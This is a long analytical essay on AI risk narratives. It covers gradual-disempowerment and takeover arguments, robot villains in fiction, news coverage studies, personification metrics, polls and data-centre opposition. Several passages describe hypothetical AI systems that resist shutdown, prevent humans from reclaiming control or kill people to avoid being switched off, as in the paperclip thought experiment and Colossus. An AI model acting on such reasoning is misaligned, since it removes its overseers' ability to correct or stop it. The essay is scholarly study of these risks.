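Shulman objected to Christiano in 2019 that a slow harm seems to leave time for correction. He thought people who had reasonably well-behaved AI would use it to build better AI and to undo damage such as manipulation by social media. If they had already lost the power to undo it, they would soon lose nearly all control, so the long, slow decline would not last in either case. Christiano conceded that the slow phase might look brief to an onlooker, with perhaps a year or so between things going wrong and a robot takeover. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, he argued that the opportunity for correction eventually closes. Once people have delegated their work to an enormous number of AI systems, those systems can stop anyone who tries to take it back.

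*Why do we need social singularity?* makes the related complaint that the scenarios in Kasirzadeh and in Kulveit and colleagues contain only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out protest and political conflict. People react to what they expect, as when depositors who fear a bank will fail rush to withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of losing influence to machines could therefore set off resistance long before machines could take that influence.

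The complaint is reasonable but overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way. Kulveit and colleagues discuss whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that a firm or country that held back would lose ground to one that did not. Coordination could still succeed, since countries have sometimes agreed to limit dangerous technology. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But resistance depends on people seeing what is happening. If critics of robot stories are right that the public overlooks harm without a villain, the correction would come later than the optimists expect.

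The theories are also hard to test. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that accumulative risk is too complex to predict. She replies that the complexity is realistic, and she calls for simulations and for monitoring of critical thresholds, but she doesn't say where those thresholds are. Until someone does, almost any bad news about AI could be taken as another step towards collapse, while no amount of good news would be evidence against the theory.

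Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These measures would show whether people were losing their economic role, and researchers could then check whether governments became less responsive as that happened. If AI took over much of the work in some countries and their governments went on serving citizens as well as before, that would count against the theory. No such measure can show in advance that the loss would be permanent.

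### The single dangerous machine

Someone could accept all of these arguments and still think that a single misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not want, is the larger danger. Wei Dai, another commenter on Christiano's post, thought the stereotyped catastrophe was still quite plausible if computing power built up before the last advance needed for such a system was made. The slow theories give no reason to doubt this, since they describe additional ways for things to go wrong. An economy that already ran on AI would also give a hostile system more to seize. Kasirzadeh accordingly wants both central control over the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that watch for damage building up in particular sectors.

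Theories about a single dangerous machine don't require it to be wicked either. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, retold by Kasirzadeh, a superintelligent machine has the job of making as many paperclips as possible. It kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns of AI catastrophe, but a page on its website, *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, rejects the argument that AI will turn on humanity out of humanlike emotion. The page also rejects the opposite picture, in which a mere machine carries on without ever knowing that people wanted something else.

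A film about the paperclip machine would still be a villain story, even though the machine has no malice, because one machine does the killing. Stopping that machine would, in principle, prevent the catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment involves many systems, and switching off any one of them would do almost nothing to prevent it.

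## What films, novels, news and pictures show

Critics of robot stories claim that popular stories personify automation. Researchers can check this by counting, but they must first decide what to count, because a story can give a machine a body, a mind or the villain's role, and many fictional machines have only some of these. Doraemon, a blue robot cat from Japanese comics, has a body and a mind but is a friend. HAL 9000, the computer that murders astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is also personified, but it is a villain and has no body apart from the spaceship it runs.

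### From Frankenstein to Skynet

The intelligent machines in Homer's *Iliad* are golden attendants who faithfully serve their maker, the god Hephaestus. The Royal Society review calls another of Hephaestus's creations, the bronze giant Talos, the "first killer robot", but Talos was doing his job when he patrolled the shores of Crete and threw stones at pirates. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is the model for later stories about creations that turn on their creators, although Shelley's creature is flesh and blood.

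The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", are biological too, as Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) point out in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*. They work for humans, then rebel and destroy them. The title stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, the company that sells the robots worldwide as cheap labour. Before the revolt, human workers have already lost their jobs and governments have armed robots as soldiers. The first robot uprising therefore follows from business and government decisions, but later writers mostly copied the uprising itself. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov named the fear of such revolts the "Frankenstein complex". In 1942 he drew up three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being.

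Once real computers existed, writers could imagine a dangerous machine that didn't walk. The BBC's *How 1984’s The Terminator predicted our AI fears* describes D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), in which the United States hands its defences to a computer. Colossus joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and threatens nuclear war unless humanity submits. HAL appeared two years later. Bangor University's *The Terminator at 40* (2024) traces the cyborg's red eyes in *The Terminator* to HAL and attributes the film's appeal to fears about the spread of computers since the 1970s.

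The Royal Society and its partners gave three reasons why so many fictional machines have bodies, even though a computer can be frightening without one. People in the West tend to regard humans as the most intelligent animals, so they picture other intelligent beings, including gods and angels, in human form. They also imagine machines doing human jobs, so a metal servant or translator resembles the person it replaces. Finally, film and television need bodies, and the simplest way to put a machine into a human drama is to have an actor play it. There are exceptions, such as HAL, which appears on screen mainly as a red light and a voice.

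The review also mentions an analysis of film subtitles, which a researcher presented at the project's first workshop. It used a collection of more than 100,000 subtitles and identified control, or the loss of it, as a recurring motif in films about AI. This is better evidence than a list of famous titles, but subtitles mostly record speech, so they are a poor guide to whether the machine has a body. People can also lose control of a power grid or a market, so the motif fits a story about a system as well as one about a robot.

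### The network and the killer

*The Terminator* (1984) contains both a robot villain and a systemic harm. Most of the film takes place in 1984, but the danger comes from a future in which the United States has entrusted its defences to Skynet, a network that then turned on humanity. A soldier from that future describes Skynet as "Hooked into everything. Trusted to run it all," which could also describe infrastructure.

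The audience sees little of this network, and the characters say the name "Skynet" only twice, according to the BBC article. The film follows one humanoid killer, the T-800, as it hunts one woman, and its director, James Cameron, called it "a science-fiction slasher film". HAL and Colossus had no bodies, and the BBC article credits Cameron with the idea of combining an out-of-control computer with a killer robot. The T-800 also uses everyday systems. It finds its targets in a phone book and learns where to go next from a message on an answering machine. But a fairly accurate summary of the plot could leave out phone books and defence networks.

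This imbalance matters to people who study military AI. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, published by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, observes that American defence officials also refer to popular culture when they explain AI. It suggests that imagining a war of Terminators may mask more mundane uses, such as data processing and decision support. The films are less misleading than the references to them, since Skynet does its worst damage from inside the command system, before it builds its robots.

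Money helps keep successful villains on screen. The Royal Society review quotes the director Lana Wachowski's complaint that studios approve new films on the basis of old ones. *The Terminator* (2024), a review in the American magazine *Reason*, counts six films and a television series in the franchise so far. The villain's role is not fixed, even within the franchise. In the second film, a T-800 with the same face as the first film's villain protects the hero.

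### Counting fictional machines

A systematic sample of fiction is more useful than famous examples, which can support almost any claim. Osawa and colleagues assembled 115 AI systems from science fiction with the help of critics and a writer from Japan's main association of science fiction authors. Two experts scored the systems on characteristics such as consciousness, human shape and network connection. The researchers then grouped similar systems statistically, which produced four types. The scores below are averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

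| Type | Systems | Consciousness | Human shape | Friendliness | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 46 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 | Astro Boy |
| Buddy | 26 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.56 | HAL 9000 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.82 | Skynet |
| Machine | 18 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.58 | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |

Human-type machines are the largest group, but they make up only 40% of the sample. This is weak support for the critics if "personify" means giving a machine a human body. The support is stronger if it means giving a machine a mind, because three of the four types, which include 97 of the 115 systems, average more than 0.8 for consciousness. Even the infrastructure in these stories usually thinks and talks. Skynet, for example, is a network, but it is also a single being that decides to kill everyone.

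The friendliness scores are stronger evidence against the critics. Human-type machines average 0.84, and their most common task is housework. Infrastructure scores about the same, and friendliness does not differ between the types by a statistically significant amount. The typical human-type machine in this sample is therefore personified but not a villain.

Infrastructure systems have also become more common. All 25 examples date from 1970 or later, and for 1996 to 2019 the paper's table lists 11 infrastructure systems and 7 human-type ones. The exact shares are uncertain because the paper gives two different totals for works after 1995, 29 in the table and 37 in the text. Still, the claim that fiction offers only walking robots fits the older works in the sample better than the newer ones.

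The experts' selection method limits all these results. They looked for works with social impact but also for unusual machines, and when a work had several AI systems, they chose the most distinctive. This is presumably why the sample includes Skynet from *The Terminator* and not the T-800, which gets nearly all the screen time. Only 7 of the 115 systems first appeared in films, while 93 came from novels. Nearly half came from Japan. The sample shows the range of machines writers have imagined but is a poor guide to what most people have watched.

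Osawa and colleagues recommend the novel *Beatless* for discussing who is responsible when an AI system that runs infrastructure makes a decision. Satoshi Hase, who wrote the novel, also co-wrote the study. The choice is reasonable, but it shows how hard it is to stop portraying AI in human form, because people in *Beatless* deal with the infrastructure through Lacia, who looks like a young woman.

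### Stories with a system at the centre

Some writers have done without a villain. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", published in 1909, eleven years before *R.U.R.*, people live alone in underground rooms and depend on a worldwide Machine for air, food, music and conversation. They come to worship it. When the music begins to jar and the bathwater begins to smell, they complain to a committee and then get used to the faults. The apparatus that repairs the Machine needs repair itself, and eventually everything fails at once. The Machine has no motives, and Forster's characters die because nobody can maintain the system they all depend on and because they adjust to each small decline instead of treating it as a warning.

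In Marshall Brain's novella *Manna* (2003), a fast-food chain installs a program that gives employees instructions through headsets for every step of their work, down to emptying a particular bin. It saves money, so competitors adopt it too. The programs at different companies start to share records, and a worker dismissed by one employer can no longer find a job at the others. Later, robots replace the workers, and the unemployed end up in bleak government housing. These terrible results come from the combined effect of business decisions that are sensible for each company. Brain's scenario is close to the shared hiring tools that Bommasani and colleagues studied nearly two decades later.

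These stories prove that a writer can make distributed harm into a plot, though it may not be easy. The Royal Society and its partners thought that storytelling favours conflict, and a robot trying to kill the heroine supplies it from the first scene. In a story about a system, the conflict has to come from the people around it. The British television drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* (2024) dealt with faulty accounting software by following the branch managers whom the Post Office had prosecuted and the executives who resisted them. It attracted millions of viewers without a robot, but its villains are still people in an organisation. It is unclear whether this makes viewers notice other faulty systems or only dislike the Post Office. Iyengar's work raised the same problem about news reports on individuals.

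Japanese fiction has plenty of embodied machines but fewer robot villains than Western fiction. According to the Royal Society, Western stories predominantly show aggressive figures like the Terminator, while Japanese stories more often present the machine as a friend, like Doraemon, or a tool, like Tetsujin-28, the giant robot of a 1956 comic. Tetsujin-28 has no will of its own and moves by remote control, so readers can hardly blame it for what it does.

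The comparison separates the effect of robot villains from that of personified machines in general, which critics usually treat together. If only robot villains hide distributed harm, people who grew up with Doraemon should notice such harm more readily than people who grew up with the Terminator. If any personified machine hides it, the two groups should differ little. A simple comparison of opinion polls can't settle this, because Japan and Britain differ in too many other ways.

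### What the news covers

People read about AI in the news as well as in fiction. In an early study of news coverage, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz (2017) examined 30 years of articles in *The New York Times*. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) summarises the study as finding growing concern about losing control of AI and growing hope for benefits such as better healthcare. The study covers only one newspaper and dates from before most readers had used a chatbot.

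Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, looked at more recent coverage in six countries. They searched a global news database for 40 AI-related terms and obtained the full text of 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, list the harms each article described. It found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles and sorted them into seven categories that MIT researchers had distilled from 56 earlier classifications of AI risk. On a test set of 300 harms, its choices agreed closely with the team's own.

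Three of the categories are relevant to robot villains. Socioeconomic and environmental harm includes job losses, inequality, concentrated power, weak regulation and the energy use of data centres. Malicious use is the use of AI for propaganda, cyberattacks or fraud. Safety failures include AI that pursues its own goals and systems that are merely unreliable or hard to understand. The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mention each category, and one article can count in several.

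| Country | Articles | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Safety failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 7,983 | 37.4 | 31.1 | 20.1 |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 36.8 | 38.0 | 18.9 |
| India | 1,255 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 14.8 |
| Australia | 561 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 14.4 |
| Israel | 266 | 25.2 | 35.0 | 21.4 |
| South Africa | 206 | 44.7 | 32.5 | 18.4 |

Stories about machines turning on people make up a minority of news about AI risk. They would count as safety failures, which appear in about 19% of all the articles, and many of those articles must concern ordinary unreliability. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appears in about 36%. It is the most common risk in the United States and South Africa, while malicious use is the most common in the other four countries. This is fairly strong evidence that journalists do not ignore the wider effects of AI.

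The study by Allaham and colleagues is weaker evidence about personification, because they sorted harms by topic and not by how the article told the story. An article headed "Robots are coming for your job", for example, would count as socioeconomic. Stories about malicious use don't fit either side of the argument well, because the villain is a swindler or a government using the machine as a weapon. Coverage that is not about robots therefore can't all be counted as coverage of systemic harms.

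The villain also varied with the outlet's politics. Among American outlets, those on the right mentioned malicious use most often, in 43.1% of their articles, and some accused the government of using AI to push a leftist agenda. Outlets on the left warned of AI spreading far-right propaganda. When right-wing outlets covered safety failures, they tended to write about extinction or loss of control, while left-wing outlets wrote about weak safeguards. The researchers gave examples of these last differences but did not count them.

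Several features of the method could affect the totals. The paper's printed instructions define the label for "existential threats" with a sentence about unequal access to AI, apparently copied from another label by mistake. This may have had little effect, as GPT-4o classified safety failures perfectly in the test set. The researchers could obtain the text of only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, largely because the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared. The search terms matter more, because they include "automated system" but not "algorithm". An article about wrongful benefit debts might never enter the sample if its author wrote only of "the algorithm" or "the department's computer". The study can show what news about AI emphasises, but not how much distributed harm goes unreported or appears under another name. It also ends before the Medicare breach and other incidents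 of 2026.

To study how people make sense of AI, Anthis and colleagues analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1,391,195 posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They used software to place words used in similar ways close together in a mathematical space and to find clusters that might correspond to topics. They used early versions of these topics to guide 57 interviews with people who worked in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after ChatGPT came out.

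They concluded that public argument about AI centers on three disputes. The first is about how to build it, by programming in expert knowledge or by letting abilities emerge from enormous amounts of computing. The second is about what kind of thing it is, from a passive tool to a humanlike "digital mind". The third is moral, mainly about whether to speed AI up or slow it down. The second dispute matters most for the claim about personification. If tool and mind are rival descriptions, then personification is only one way to describe AI, and people who discuss AI are often aware that they are choosing between descriptions.

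The interviewees also struggled to say who was responsible for AI's effects on society, one of four difficulties that, according to the researchers, lead people to adopt one picture or another. This suggests that personification might sometimes result from confusion about responsibility as well as cause it. But the interviewees were professionals recruited through LinkedIn events, and the researchers aimed to build a theory, not to test one. The study describes the pictures in use but doesn't establish that the public favours the digital mind.

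### Measuring personification in a sentence

A text's topic doesn't show whether the writer treats the machine as a person. *ANTHROSCORE* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to measure this. English speakers normally use "he" or "she" for people and "it" for things. If a sentence about a machine would still read naturally with "she" replacing the word for the machine, the writer is probably describing the machine as if it were a person.

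One of their examples is "The machine learning model will start to become aware of the visual world." To score it, a computer removes "The machine learning model" and leaves a blank. It then runs a language model that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict missing words, and which gives a probability for every word that might fill the blank. The computer adds up the probabilities of the human pronouns (he, she, him, her) and, separately, those of the non-human ones (it, its). The score is the natural logarithm of their ratio:

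score = ln (probability of human pronouns ÷ probability of non-human pronouns)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human pronouns total 0.30 and the non-human ones 0.10. The ratio is 3, so the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. For the sentence "We tested the machine learning model on 500 photographs", suppose the totals are 0.01 and 0.60. The ratio is 1 to 60, so the score is about −4.1. A score of zero means both kinds of pronoun are equally likely.

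Cheng and colleagues applied the method to the abstracts of about 600,000 papers in computer science and statistics and another 55,000 in computational linguistics. They also applied it to 13,719 news headlines, with their opening lines, from articles that cited papers in the larger collection. They scored sentences about algorithms, models, systems and similar things. Personification in the papers rose between 2007 and 2023, and papers on language models had more of it than others. Headlines had more personification than abstracts but showed no significant rise over time.

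Critics are right that headlines personify technology more than the underlying research does, but most sentences about technology in these collections treat it as a thing. In a random sample of sentences, the average score was −3.28, which corresponds to non-human pronouns being about 27 times as likely as human ones.

To check the method, two of its inventors read 400 sentences without seeing the scores and judged which ones attributed feelings, actions or thoughts to a machine. The higher a sentence's score, the more likely they were to have picked it out. But a sentence can also score high when its writer denies that a machine has a human trait. In one high-scoring example from the paper, the writer says that large language models "don't actually think". The sentence scores high because thinking is something people do.

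Another high-scoring example comes from the news: "The algorithms also picked up on racial biases linking Black people to weapons." The sentence makes algorithms the actors and also tells readers about a harm that has nothing to do with killer robots. Cheng and colleagues write in their introduction that humanlike metaphors distract from the harm AI does to real people, but here readers learn of the harm through such a metaphor. It may still displace blame, since the sentence leaves out whoever chose the training data. A low-scoring sentence describes Microsoft as "betting heavily" on putting OpenAI's models into its products, which makes a company the actor. The researchers advise authors to watch their verbs and write, for instance, that a model's performance is poor instead of that it "struggles". However, the score does not distinguish between a machine that struggles and one that attacks,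 although a struggling machine hardly resembles a villain.

### Robots in the picture library

Readers may see a news article's picture before its text. The Royal Society review reports that stock images of AI tend to show a white plastic man with Caucasian features, and that many British news outlets use the Terminator to illustrate AI safety. The BBC article likewise mentions picture editors who routinely use the T-800's metal skull. The review's explanation is that editors short of time and money choose familiar, sensational images. It also objects to the white robots because they fit a racist tradition that associates whiteness with intelligence.

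The evidence on these images is thinner than the evidence on text. The review drew on workshop discussions and called for studies of ten years of media coverage to establish how common they are. A useful count would compare each picture with its article. If an article on biased hiring software appeared beneath a picture of a metal skull, Allaham and colleagues' method would record a social harm, but a reader who only glanced at the page would see a killer robot. Counts of text alone could therefore understate how often the news personifies AI. Editors who want to avoid robot pictures also need alternatives, and a benefits rule or a shared hiring score is hard to photograph. The review suggests using ant colonies and bees to show intelligence without a single body, or showing everyday places where people already use AI.

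### The same film, different viewers

Many specialists are confident that they know how these stories affect the public. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020, who complained that AI is presented as either a miracle cure or a threat, including "embodied robots taking our jobs". The paper concludes that the dominant stories distract and mislead the public. But Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied experts' beliefs about the stories rather than the stories themselves, and that their questions partly led the experts to treat the dominant stories as given. They did not interview members of the public, so the study is evidence only of what scholars think, though the scholars may well be right.

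A count of robots in films and headlines, however accurate, can't show how they affect audiences, because people take different things from the same material. The AI researcher Michael Wooldridge thinks the Terminator makes people worry about the wrong dangers and distracts them from the right ones. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and now warns that AI may end human history, saw the film in 1984. According to a profile that the BBC article cites, he enjoyed it and was pleased that Skynet was a neural network because it made the technology look promising.

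## What people worry about, and whether headlines change it

In one survey, a quarter of the British people who described artificial intelligence in their own words mentioned robots. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal published the results in *Scary Robots* (2019), taking the title from one of the answers. They surveyed 1,078 people from a market research panel and weighted the answers to represent the UK population. Of those who had heard of AI, 622 said how they would describe it to a friend. About 42% of the descriptions were plausible, such as those that mentioned computers that learn or make decisions.

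Cave and colleagues worried about the robot answers because they thought people who imagine AI with a body might focus on "gun-toting killer robots" and miss the problem of biased algorithms. The survey did not test this, and someone who mentions a robot may be thinking of a robot vacuum cleaner. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, and two of them named *The Terminator*, but films may have influenced others, since people often forget where they got an idea.

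Respondents who had heard of AI also judged eight statements about its future, four hopeful and four fearful. The table shows the results for the fears. People count as concerned, or as thinking a fear likely, only if they chose one of the three most extreme points on a ten-point scale.

| Fear | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People rely too much on machines, which replace them in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 35% |
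| Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| People come to prefer AI's company to other people's | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| People enhance their bodies until they are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The best-known fear, that people would come to depend on machines through many separate decisions, doesn't involve a villain. It worried slightly more respondents than powerful computers did. This counts against the idea that a robot uprising dominated the public imagination in 2019, but the comparison is rough. The researchers acknowledged mistakenly mixing relationships into a statement meant to be about jobs, and the statement about powerful computers doesn't mention an attack. None of the eight statements covered biased decisions or wrongful debts, so the survey can't show whether people underrated those harms.

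Two other results fit poorly with the idea that the media had led people to see AI as a robot villain. People with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard that computers might become more powerful than humans (39%, against 47% of better-off people). This surprised Cave and colleagues, given how often British tabloids illustrate AI news with the Terminator. And when the 62% of respondents who felt unable to influence AI explained why, many pointed to companies, scientists and politicians. One wrote that "companies will go ahead regardless of what the individual thinks". Others, however, thought that nobody could stop the technology.

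### Polls since ChatGPT

American attitudes to AI became much more negative in 2023 and have changed little since. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. The share who felt more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and it was 52% again in June 2026. In the first half of 2023, millions of people tried ChatGPT and leading scientists signed a public statement about the risk of extinction, but the trend can't show which mattered more.

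Questions about particular harms are more informative. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) asked 1,320 American citizens in June and July 2026 what effect they expected AI to have in 13 areas. For personal privacy and data security, 6% expected a positive effect and 69% expected a negative one, a net score of −63. The scores were −50 for children's safety online, −46 for jobs and −39 for the accuracy of news and information online. Medical research was the only area with a positive score, +41.

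People have these fears, and none of them depends on a robot villain. But the score for the effectiveness of government services was only −7, the mildest of the negative scores. Critics of robot stories could take this as a sign that the public underrates distributed harm, since these services include automated benefits systems, which are among its clearest examples. The question was about effectiveness, though, and someone could expect AI to shorten queues at the benefits office and still worry that it will send out wrongful demands for money.

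The share of people who fear extinction depends heavily on the question:

| Poll | What it measured | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concern about AI as a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concern that "a technology will cause the end of the human race" | 41% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Belief that AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
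| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Naming AI as one of the two most important issues | 6% |

The last two rows come from the same 3,008 registered voters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, points out that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues. If so few people treat AI as a priority, fear of extinction can hardly have displaced many of their other political concerns. It also means that few voters prioritized any other harm from AI.

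In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, which covered technology in general and not only AI, 41% of respondents worried about the end of the human race, compared with 84% who worried about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy and 76% about government surveillance. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a Chapman University survey in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change, cyberterrorism or running out of money.

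Polls that contrast catastrophe with present harm can miss the villain people fear most, which is a human using AI. Commenting on Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Brian O'Neill said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. Such harm is already happening, but its culprit is human. High concern about misinformation is not necessarily concern about a system either, since respondents may be thinking of a foreign government or of the ordinary workings of social media.

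### The fight over data centres

Public reaction to data centres is a better test, because they are infrastructure. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that the share of Americans who opposed a data centre within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January 2026 to 50% in October.

Other polls found more opposition, partly because they asked the question differently. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported a March Gallup survey in which 71% opposed "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Gallup offered four answers, all either for or against. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also let people say that they neither supported nor opposed construction, and found 49% opposed at about the same time and 61% by July.

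Gallup has asked about nuclear power plants in similar words since 2001, and opposition to a local plant has never exceeded 63%. In March 2026 it was 53%, well below the figure for data centres. Infrastructure can evidently become unpopular without the famous accidents and decades of frightening films that nuclear power has had, since data centres have had neither.

Opponents of data centres have also taken political action. In early March, States Newsroom's *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* (2026) reported efforts to pause construction in at least 11 states. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. On 4 June, New York's legislature voted for a one-year halt on state permits for data centres that can draw more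 than 20 megawatts, according to a North Dakota Legislature memo (2026). New York then became the first state with a statewide moratorium. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a law firm's alert, adds that Texas halted new grid connections pending an audit and that more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centres by August. Demonstrators in Imperial, California, marched against expansion in July, and by early August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, as Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you*.

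By October, Americans were more likely to oppose than support candidates who favoured building data centres, the reverse of Politico's result in January. After the November midterm elections, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* called the issue's effect on the vote huge, although an opinion poll can't establish that on its own.

Opponents of data centres mostly gave reasons that involved distributed harm. When Gallup asked them in April to explain their opposition in their own words, half mentioned the resources data centres use, with 18% naming water and 18% naming energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, and about a fifth mentioned traffic, crowding or other effects on local life. Concerns about AI itself accounted for a small part of the opposition. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*, found that the share of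 Americans who thought data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs grew from 38% in January to 50% in the summer. Higher electricity bills are a distributed harm because many companies, utilities and regulators affect the price.

This evidence makes it hard to maintain that the public can't see infrastructural harm. Even Luccioni and LaCroix describe resistance to data centres as "a direct political reaction" to such problems. The campaign against data centres shows that a system can provoke anger without a robot, but data centres are unusually visible, so it doesn't show that people would notice a faulty eligibility rule.

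Opposition to data centres is also separate from opinions about AI. Opposition rose by 12 points in the Annenberg surveys, but expectations of AI's effect on the country did not change significantly. Of the people who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month, 29% expected it to harm the country, compared with 54% of those who had not used it. Yet 60% of the frequent users opposed a local data centre, nearly as many as the 64% of non-users. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* found that few people claimed to know a lot about data centres, so people can object to them without understanding them well.

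The polls suggest that the groups most afraid of catastrophe also care more about data centres, which is evidence against the idea that this fear distracts people from infrastructure. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In the Annenberg survey, 69% of Democrats, who are more often liberal, opposed local data centres, compared with 54% of Republicans. Politico recorded its highest opposition in October, a month after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had drawn public attention to the risk of extinction. These are only correlations, and people who dislike AI companies may worry about everything the companies do. Opposition might also have risen even faster without the talk of extinction.

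### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that directly tested the distraction hypothesis. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses and methods beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient finding afterwards.

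The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present harms, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines like those in *The New York Times*. Study 1 took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans.

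Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they judged how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi called this measure capability, but later realised that it might mix up how probable an outcome is with how much it would matter. In Study 2, participants therefore rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three measures.

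The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
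| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Adjusting it means raising it to account for the number of tests. This matters here because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if all of them were false, about three should have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance.

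The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing catastrophe and, in Study 1, immediate harm as well. This is the opposite of distracting people from immediate harm. It gives some support to Luccioni and LaCroix's suspicion that warnings make AI seem powerful, but it doesn't show that anyone would pay more for the product.

In Study 3, people in every group thought that immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took the question literally, since few harms could matter as much as the end of humanity. Some may have found the catastrophe hard to imagine when judging its impact.

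One result does point towards distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. Narrowly missing the conventional threshold is a weak reason to dismiss this result. Study 3 gives a stronger reason to doubt it, because it had more people and found a small change in the other direction. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so it is compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 but hard to reconcile with one of 0.42. The studies also differed in ways that could matter, since half of the people in Study 2 were British and each person there rated only one statement of each kind.

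The evidence therefore weighs against a large distraction effect but doesn't rule out a small one. The paper's title makes a stronger claim, though Hoes and Gilardi are more careful in their results, reporting no "consistent evidence" of distraction. The University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, omits the result from Study 2. Hoes concludes in the press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones, which is about as much as the data can support.

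Critics who think talk of catastrophe distracts people from other dangers could still object to the rating scales. Someone can rate every danger nine out of ten but has limited time to read the news and only one vote. If catastrophe takes up people's time without reducing their concern about other dangers, the ratings might not show it. The participants also answered right after reading a handful of headlines, so the study can't show how months of such coverage would affect them.

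### Which warnings move people

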